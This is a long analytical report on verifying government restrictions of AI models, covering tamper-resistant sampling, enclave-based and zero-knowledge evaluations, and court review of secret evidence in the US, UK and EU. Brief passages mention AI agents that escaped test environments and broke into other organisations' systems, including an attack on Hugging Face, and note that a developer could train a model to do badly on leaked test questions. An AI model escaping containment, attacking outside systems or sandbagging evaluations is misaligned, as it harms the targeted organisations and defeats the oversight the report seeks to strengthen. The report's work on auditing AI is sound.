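The agency must not be able to influence the draw, so the sample should come from a source it doesn't control, such as a public lottery held after the records are sealed. Nobody can predict the fingerprint of the sealed records, but deriving the sample from it would still let the agency cheat. Before sealing the records, the agency could change a comma, compute the new fingerprint and see which items it selects, then repeat until the sample misses every bad item. With a 3.6% chance of success each time, this attack, which cryptographers call grinding, would take about 28 tries on average, or less than a second on a laptop.

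*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same sequence for a more ambitious purpose, which is to let rival parties check what each other's AI chips are doing. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic and commit to it, and reviewers would examine random samples in rooms with no outside connection.

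A reviewer can't find errors in records they never received. The transcripts that OpenAI first gave METR after the Hugging Face attack held only about 30% of the relevant activity, so even a perfect random sample of them would have missed the rest. The reviewer also needs the complete list of runs, including failed and abandoned ones, and should compare it with the computer system's own logs.

### Tests inside protected hardware

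In an ordinary test of a private model, either the developer hands over the model, or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers and has to trust that nobody keeps them. UK AISI has relied on guarantees that companies will not log its questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that learned the questions could train its model to do badly on them.

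A secure enclave lets both sides keep their secrets. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, it makes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The chip signs this fingerprint using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to check that the attestation came from a genuine chip, then compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

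*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test works with this equipment. One party starts the enclave, and both check the attestation. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. Each side then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. Either side can black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. After the test, the enclave releases the result to whoever the parties have chosen and shuts down.

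OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first pilot with a government institute, which the nonprofit carried out in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Nothing in the test was secret, so the pilot showed that the software worked but not that either side would trust it with anything valuable.

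*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of such a test. The team ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in enclaves on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves worked only on ordinary processors, not the graphics chips that normally run AI models. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a graphics chip without an enclave, it produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and the slower processors accounted for the rest of the 48-fold difference.

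An attested test is still affordable. Five hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents for an ordinary run. The effect on the result is a bigger problem. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to save memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. With a threshold of 55%, the two scores would have led to opposite decisions.

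Newer graphics chips also have enclaves, and in 2026 Trask and colleagues used one for what they believe was the first test to protect both one organisation's private model and another's private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that the MLCommons consortium had never run on any model, covering subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's government AI safety institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content. Trask and colleagues cite a figure from the chip maker Nvidia that puts the extra computing at under 5%. The legal agreements and the code review took the longest.

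The test left some gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. AVERI ran the test without being able to inspect all of the code, because Google's software for running Gemini includes private components that were too difficult to replace. Outsiders can't rebuild every layer of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so AVERI was relying heavily on the party it was testing. A government agency that tested a model in its own building and verified its own attestations would give outsiders the same reason for doubt.

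AVERI's staff also decrypted the answers and marked them. An attestation could therefore show which questions the model received and what it answered, but not whether a human marked the answers correctly. Checking the marking still requires a second marker or a random audit.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, while the most powerful models take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, says current enclaves are unsuitable for running models that large at scale. It also warns that they give limited protection against physical tampering with the chip, which matters if the machine is in the building of a party that wants to cheat.

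In principle, this method suits the NSA's tests well. A developer might refuse to give the agency its model, and the agency can't type an unknown software flaw into a company's service without revealing it. American officials are exploring the technology. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, CAISI has signed a research agreement to use OpenMined's software. NIST says the work will inform voluntary standards, which is a much more modest goal than testing a frontier model on classified questions.

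### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total, 5. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the program ran and the total is right, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Unlike an enclave, the method doesn't require trust in a chip maker.

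Running a language model is also a computation, but it takes billions of multiplications for every word. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and then proves that those parameters turn a given question into a given answer. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used short proofs of this kind to certify benchmark scores for models whose parameters stay private. The largest language-type models they tried were small transformers, far smaller than any model a government would restrict.

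The technique has since become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from several universities and companies. It was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that one H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't require access to the parameters. Generating a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

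At that speed, proofs for 300 answers of about 1,000 tokens each would take roughly 47 minutes on one chip, plus a one-time 39 minutes to commit to the model. But *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the single token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, its machine-checked mathematics and its working code all describe exactly the same system, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

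FlashProve and Sable also have a more basic limitation: they prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model, not the model itself. They need the copy because a proof requires exact arithmetic, while commercial models run on rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can change slightly from one run to the next. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that customers do not use this copy. Solberg's measurements suggest that the difference is small for many purposes. His copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard exams. A gap that size would matter only for a model close to a threshold.

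Sable proves every token of an answer and handles much longer texts. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and after about 20,000 proofs someone could work out the model's parameters. Solberg recommends Sable for models that are already public.

Checking random parts of a model's computation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares the two approaches on Llama-2-7B. A full proof with an older system took 388 seconds, while committing to a record of the computation took about 6 milliseconds and checking a random path through it took 12 milliseconds. But each check reveals some of the model's parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines sampling with proofs. Its largest test was a single run on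 a model with 70 billion parameters.

Song's system also uses random sampling, and it works on the model that customers actually use. If a cheating provider gets a share σ of the computation wrong, k random checks will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half of the computation wrong and 105 checks, the chance of escaping is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for grinding of up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the total chance of success to about 1 in 2 trillion. But at this setting a provider could get just under half of the work wrong and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of checks from 105 to 691 in each of three groups. The proofs are also slow. One for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, even at a weaker setting that allows for about a billion attempts and a total chance of success of up to 1 in a million.

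| | Model | Speed or cost | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues (enclave) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Model and questions |
| Trask and colleagues (enclave) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing | Model and questions |
| FlashProve (proof) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second, 70 to 95 times normal chip time | Model |
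| Solberg (proof) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Nothing reliably |
| Song (sampled proof) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof at the weaker setting | Model and hidden instructions |

The proof systems in the table are designed to let a customer who knows the question check which model answered it. In a secret government test, the public may know the model but not the questions. A proof for the public would have to hide the questions and answers and also show that the answers were marked correctly. This is mathematically possible in principle, but none of these experiments did it for a large model.

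Hacking tests are especially hard to check with proofs because a model attacking a simulated network exchanges hundreds of messages with other computers, and a proof about the model doesn't cover what those computers did. FlashProve's published speed is for stretches of 1,024 tokens, and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens. For now, proofs are more useful for a narrower task that Constantin mentions, letting evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

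### Why a correct score can still mislead

Together, these methods could show that the agency ran its stated test honestly on Model E and that 162 is the correct score, but the restriction could still be a mistake. The 300 questions might test facts from a hacking textbook, which is a poor way to measure whether a model can break into a real network. Or a free model might get 160 of them right. Even a perfect proof of the score wouldn't reveal either problem. A reviewer could find both in an afternoon by reading the questions and asking for a comparison test.

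Honest testing can also miss a danger. If the sealed rules allow one attempt per task, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will look harmless, even though an attacker can keep trying. Sealing the rules can make this worse, because testers who see an attempt nearly succeed may feel bound to stop at the limit. A better file would set the rules for the official score and also require testers to keep trying afterwards and report those results separately.

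In June, officials could have sealed the Amazon report and their own test plan within minutes of receiving the report, and a second laboratory could have rerun the recorded prompts within days. These steps would have settled what Fable did in those examples, but the two sides already largely agreed on that. They disagreed about how much else the bypass unlocked, which no one has tested, so there is no result to audit, attest or prove.

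## How courts and regulators test evidence that the public cannot see

Sealed files, random audits and second laboratories work only if the agency is willing to use them. A court can order an unwilling agency to produce its evidence and cancel a restriction that the evidence doesn't support. Judges have dealt with secret evidence for decades, mostly in disputes about foreign investment, sanctions and terrorism. An AI developer that challenges a restriction will mostly have to rely on rules from those cases.

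### What American courts make the government show

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had answered the committee's questions, but nobody had told the company what the evidence was.

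Federal law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision in such cases. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. Constitutional due process requires the government to tell the company what action it is taking, show it the unclassified evidence, and give it a chance to rebut it. The government did not have to reveal anything classified or convince the judges that the wind farms were a threat. The two sides settled the following year.

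The *Ralls* rule helps a company very little if the decisive evidence is classified. It would be more useful in a case like Fable's, where the first evidence came from a private company. Anthropic could have asked for the Amazon report and any unclassified part of the Commerce Department's own evaluation.

The D.C. Circuit applied the same principle in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that the listing had reputational and legal consequences, so the department should have given Hesai notice of the unclassified material and a meaningful chance to respond before it finalised the listing. Hesai didn't need to own property like a wind farm to have this right. A developer that the government publicly calls a security risk could make a similar argument.

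Notice only helps if somebody then examines the evidence. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the same list, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Judge Rudolph Contreras, in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), found that the department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. Contreras pointed out that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant-formula company. He suspended the listing, and the department gave up the case two months later.

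The judge asked whether the facts set Xiaomi apart from companies that the department had left alone. He didn't need a security clearance or an engineering degree to answer that. A comparison test answers much the same question about an AI model.

### TikTok and the evidence that judges put aside

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. To defend the law, the government gave the D.C. Circuit statements from intelligence officials with long passages that TikTok's lawyers weren't allowed to read, and TikTok objected. In December 2024 the court upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public filings. The Supreme Court also upheld the law in January 2025 without using the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court hadn't considered it, because he thought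 secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional concerns.

TikTok still lost, even though the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The judges accepted the government's prediction that China could do this, based on China's behaviour elsewhere and its legal power over ByteDance. A court can therefore refuse to look at secret evidence and still rule for the government on fairly thin public evidence, if it defers to official predictions about national security.

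A judge who ignores the secret file protects a company from accusations it cannot answer, but may also miss evidence in the company's favour. For example, the Energy Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes were classified, so a judge who ignored the classified file would not have learned of them.

### Two rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced the fullest court rulings so far on a restriction of an AI model. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, from 2010, covers sensitive military systems, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly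 to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results within a month of each other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she wrote that a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael contained the government's whole rationale. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.

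Anthropic's staff answered in sworn statements that once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't change it, shut it down or see how the Pentagon uses it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before installing it. The government offered no evidence against any of this and stopped defending Michael's main claim. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

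She also found that Anthropic should have had notice, because the decision rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company "could have readily dispelled". Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The 2010 law lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses, but the government gave no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice. The government later filed the entire record on the public docket.

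This is good evidence for the *Ralls* rule. The four pages setting out the central technical claim against Anthropic contained nothing the government wanted to keep secret, and the claim was discredited soon after the company's engineers could read them.

Lin also checked whether officials had considered milder measures, as the 2010 law requires. Hegseth had written that none were reasonably available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

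On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person, even one with good intentions, may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government wants.

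The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. Katsas acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no "kill switch". But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and he wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin had thought the worry about future versions wasn't urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install them. Both points seem right. Anthropic's control over training might lead the Pentagon to want another supplier eventually, but the Pentagon's control over installation gave it time to hear from Anthropic first.

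The majority excused the lack of advance notice because it concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. The majority's reasoning makes it easy for an agency to act before it hears a response. Hegseth had already announced in public, "This decision is final," and an official who has said that is unlikely to be persuaded by a later reply.

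The decision is also hard to reconcile with the Hesai ruling, which different judges on the same court had issued five weeks earlier. Hesai, a Chinese sensor company, was entitled to respond before it was listed, but Anthropic, an American AI company, had to respond after its designation. The majority explained that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing military needs in an active conflict against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

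CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the majority's view that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses national security. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised a similar concern in her dissent, arguing that the 2018 law is about deceptive acts such as sabotage, and that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

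On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

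### Why export-control orders are harder to challenge

Lin and Contreras both used the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this kind of review, so a court can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to examine whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick weighed the evidence about Fable sensibly.

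A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, but this argument rarely succeeds. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in China's Xinjiang region, on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act doesn't cover human-rights concerns. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. The company had to show that the department had violated a clear command in the statute, not just that it had misjudged the evidence or arguably misread the law, and the court concluded that it probably couldn't.

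Anthropic might have had a better case than a yarn maker in Xinjiang, because the Commerce Department had advised for years that using software remotely isn't an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

Constitutional claims also survive the exemption. One is the right to see and answer unclassified evidence, which *Ralls* recognized even though the law in that case also barred ordinary review. Another is freedom of speech. In June, Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Lin's later finding of retaliation makes that suspicion more reasonable, but her case involved different officials and a different decision. Anthropic would need evidence that Lutnick's order had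 the same motive, and the government could point to the Amazon report as another explanation.

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which Legion said was integral to building and running its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's export-control powers. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

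Legion faces problems that Anthropic would not. Lutnick's letter wasn't addressed to Legion and, on its face, restricted only foreigners. The government can argue that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, cut off American customers. Legion would reply that Anthropic had no other reliable way to comply.

A week after Legion sued, Lutnick lifted the controls, so the case may now be moot, with nothing left for the court to decide. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls on Fable, which should help Legion. The court does not seem to have ruled on the order. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in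 a separate lawsuit in September, cites Legion's complaint but no decision in the case.

Courts can be too slow to help even a company with a strong case. On 11 March, Anthropic filed an emergency request to suspend its supply-chain designation, and the D.C. Circuit denied the request 28 days later, on 8 April. The order against Fable lasted only 18 days. A government can therefore take a model off the market for a few weeks and lift the restriction before any judge has looked at the evidence.

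### Closed hearings and special advocates in Britain

British courts can hear secret evidence under a closed material procedure, which Parliament extended to most civil cases in the Justice and Security Act 2013. An AI company that challenged a national-security restriction in the High Court could end up in one. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government asks the judge to allow the procedure. The judge has to find that an ordinary trial would require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
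2. A government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of the excluded party. The advocate is not the party's own lawyer and does not answer to it.
3. The advocate talks to the party and its lawyers to learn their side of the case.
4. The government gives the advocate the closed evidence. From then on, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party. The party can still send written messages, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge them.
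5. The advocate argues that some of the closed evidence should be open, or that the party should at least get a summary. If the government refuses to disclose something after the judge orders it to, the judge can stop it from relying on that material.
6. The court holds open hearings for everyone, and closed ones without the party, its lawyers or the public. In the closed hearings, the advocate questions the government's witnesses.
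7. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one.

This has a big advantage over the American approach in the TikTok case, because someone whose job is to find faults in the secret evidence can read it. As Lord Kerr wrote in *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead."

Special advocates have complained for years that they usually can't take instructions after they have seen the closed evidence. In a hypothetical AI case, a secret report states that Model F wrote working attack code in 14 of 20 attempts on 3 March. The developer knows that on that date the government's laboratory had only an early version, without the training that makes Model F refuse such requests. The report doesn't name the version, so the advocate has no reason to question it. The developer would spot the mistake if told the date of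 the test, but the advocate can't contact the developer about it.

Advocates can seek the court's permission to ask the developer a question, but they rarely do, because the government sees the request and can object. The question may also reveal how the advocate plans to challenge the evidence.

The government replied in a 2011 consultation paper that an advocate could give away a secret by accident. A harmless-sounding question such as "Were you in Leeds on 4 May?" could reveal to a suspect that an informant was there. The government also points out that advocates can get permission when a question is safe, and that they have often got more evidence disclosed without it.

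This reply is strong when the secret is a person's identity, but weaker for most questions about an AI test. A developer learns very little from being asked which versions it had supplied by March, and an advocate could ask a standard list of such questions before opening the secret file. The advocate would also need help from an engineer with security clearance, because a lawyer may not notice that a missing version number matters.

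British judges have put some limits on secrecy. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions, even if the details stay secret. The Court of Appeal applied the same minimum in 2010 to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. But the Supreme Court held in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) that this minimum doesn't apply in every kind of case, so an AI developer could not be sure of getting it.

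Bank Mellat's case is a useful precedent for a company in Anthropic's position. In 2009 the British Treasury banned the country's financial firms from dealing with the bank, alleging that it had helped finance Iran's nuclear programme. At the Treasury's insistence, the Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, then said that the secret material had made no difference. In 2013 a majority struck down the ban because the Treasury hadn't given the bank a chance to respond beforehand and hadn't properly explained why it singled out one bank when others could provide the same services. If the government bans one AI model and leaves an equally capable one on the market, the banned model's developer will probably cite this case.

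### What European judges require after Kadi

In 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), usually called *Kadi II*, the EU Court of Justice set out how judges should review such decisions:

- The authority has to give the person its reasons, and judges have to check that at least one of them has a solid factual basis. If the person disputes the reasons, it is up to the authority to support them.
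- If the authority says that evidence is too sensitive for the person to see, the judges look at it themselves and decide whether that is true.
- If it is true, the judges try to find a compromise, such as a summary. They also consider whether to give the secret evidence less weight because the person couldn't answer it.
- If the authority won't give the evidence to the judges either, they decide the case without it.

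Kadi won. The court thought most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but the EU institutions had relied on the UN's summary of its reasons and produced no evidence to support them.

EU courts don't have special advocates, so the judges have to find the flaws in secret evidence themselves. To partly make up for this, the rules let them give less weight to evidence that the affected party couldn't answer. For example, if a secret report claims that a foreign group has used a model for attacks, a judge could accept the report as genuine but still treat it as weak evidence, because the developer had no chance to challenge it with its own user records.

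The last of the court's rules, that officials can rely on secret intelligence only if they show it to the court, probably has the most practical effect. An agency that offered judges only an assurance like the one Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress, that the Fable order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", would almost certainly lose under this rule. The main drawback is delay. Kadi's assets were frozen for over a decade, and the UN had already taken him off its list by the time of the judgment.

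### How the EU AI Act can restrict a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, its own process for restricting general-purpose AI models. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The process can start with a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, who can send one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can also start the process without an alert.

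The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, which the Act calls the provider. A request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's normal interface or by other technical means, including source code. This is much more than CAISI can demand under its voluntary agreements.

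If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce the risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises from the provider instead. Anthropic's June deal with the Commerce Department was similar, except that the department had already taken the model off the market.

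The provider has a right to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. If the matter is too urgent for this, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Even under this urgent procedure, Anthropic would have been entitled to the grounds and an early review, which is more than it got in June.

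The Commission has to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release would harm security. In most cases these rules keep the evidence from the public and rival companies but not from the provider, which supplied much of it. An alert based on a rival's information or a member state's intelligence is harder to handle, because the Commission would have to decide how much the provider needs to see to respond. *Kadi II* suggests that EU judges would not accept a bare conclusion.

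A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within about two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. These cases often take well over a year. The provider can ask the court to suspend the measure in the meantime, but it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges don't often accept lost sales as irreparable.

The Act doesn't cover AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It also preserves the member states' own powers over national security, which the EU treaties leave to them. If the French government restricted a model because of classified intelligence, it would act under French law, and the company would have to challenge the restriction in French courts.

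The first test of the new powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, Euronews had reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

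Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this conduct, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had never been on sale, so OpenAI would have a serious argument. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on the market. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts. Neither investigation is a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission could close both without restricting any model.

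### Who sees the evidence, and when

| | Who sees the evidence? | Who can challenge it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public listings and investment orders | The company sees the unclassified part | The company | Before the decision, unless the government shows that it was urgent |
| US exclusion under the 2018 supply-chain law | Anthropic got the supporting materials 16 days after the decision | The company, only in the D.C. Circuit | Afterwards in urgent cases. Anthropic waited almost seven months for a ruling |
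| US export-control letter | The government, and perhaps the company for unclassified parts | The company or possibly a customer, on narrow grounds | Afterwards |
| British closed material procedure | The judge and special advocate see everything the government relies on. The party sees the open part and sometimes a summary | The party on the open part, the advocate on the rest | Usually months after the decision |
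| EU courts after *Kadi II* | The party gets the reasons and whatever is safe to disclose. Judges see the rest | The party | Often more than a year after the decision |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and, for the most part, the provider | The provider, before the Commission and then in court | At least 10 working days before a measure, or soon afterwards if it is urgent |

As written, the AI Act's procedure looks best for a developer, because it comes before the restriction and the provider learns the grounds. It is also the least tested, since the Commission has not yet used it to take a model off the market. The British procedure is better when the decisive evidence really is secret. The American rules can work well when the evidence is unclassified and someone enforces them, as in Xiaomi's case, but the government can avoid most of them by issuing an export-control letter.

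Nearly all of these systems are weakest in urgent cases. American courts and the AI Act both let officials act before holding a hearing if waiting would be unsafe, as it sometimes will be with a dangerous model. The AI Act handles this better because it requires officials who skip the hearing to hold one soon afterwards. A similar duty in the United States would have let Anthropic present its comparison tests to the Commerce Department within days and get a written answer.

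These procedures protect the company in the dispute much better than anyone else. A hospital that loses a tool it used to find security flaws usually has no right to see the evidence, and neither does a researcher who wants to check it. They usually have to rely on the evidence coming out in court. That happened in the supply-chain case, and anyone can now read Michael's four-page memorandum.

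## What Congress and the public have been able to find out

Members of Congress and the public mostly have to ask for the unclassified evidence behind a restriction, whereas a company that sues over the restriction may get to see it. On 18 June 2026, four members of the House of Representatives sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions about the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were still offline. The letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), came from Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. They asked for a reply by 26 June and suggested a classified roundtable if necessary.

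Lutnick does not seem to have replied publicly, and there is no public sign of a classified briefing, though he may have replied or given a briefing privately. Some answers have come out through leaked letters, testimony and Anthropic's statements.

### The twelve questions

| What the members asked | Public answer by December 2026 | Who gave it | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which legal powers did the department use? | A 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule on foreign military-intelligence users | Lutnick, in a letter that reporters obtained | Firm on these two |
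| 2. Did it follow the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies? | There was no interagency review, and the law did not require one | Jeffrey Kessler, in testimony | Firm on the lack of a review, weak on why |
| 3. What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | None | Nobody | Unanswered |
| 4. Which technical evaluations supported the order, and who did them? | CAISI does the department's assessments | Kessler | Weak, because he named no test |
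| 5. Do other models have the same ability, and did the department test them all alike? | Weaker models found the same flaws | Anthropic | Detailed, but from an interested party, and silent on the department's own tests |
| 6. When and how did officials first raise their concerns? | In calls on 11 and 12 June | Anonymous officials and Anthropic sources | Fairly firm in outline |
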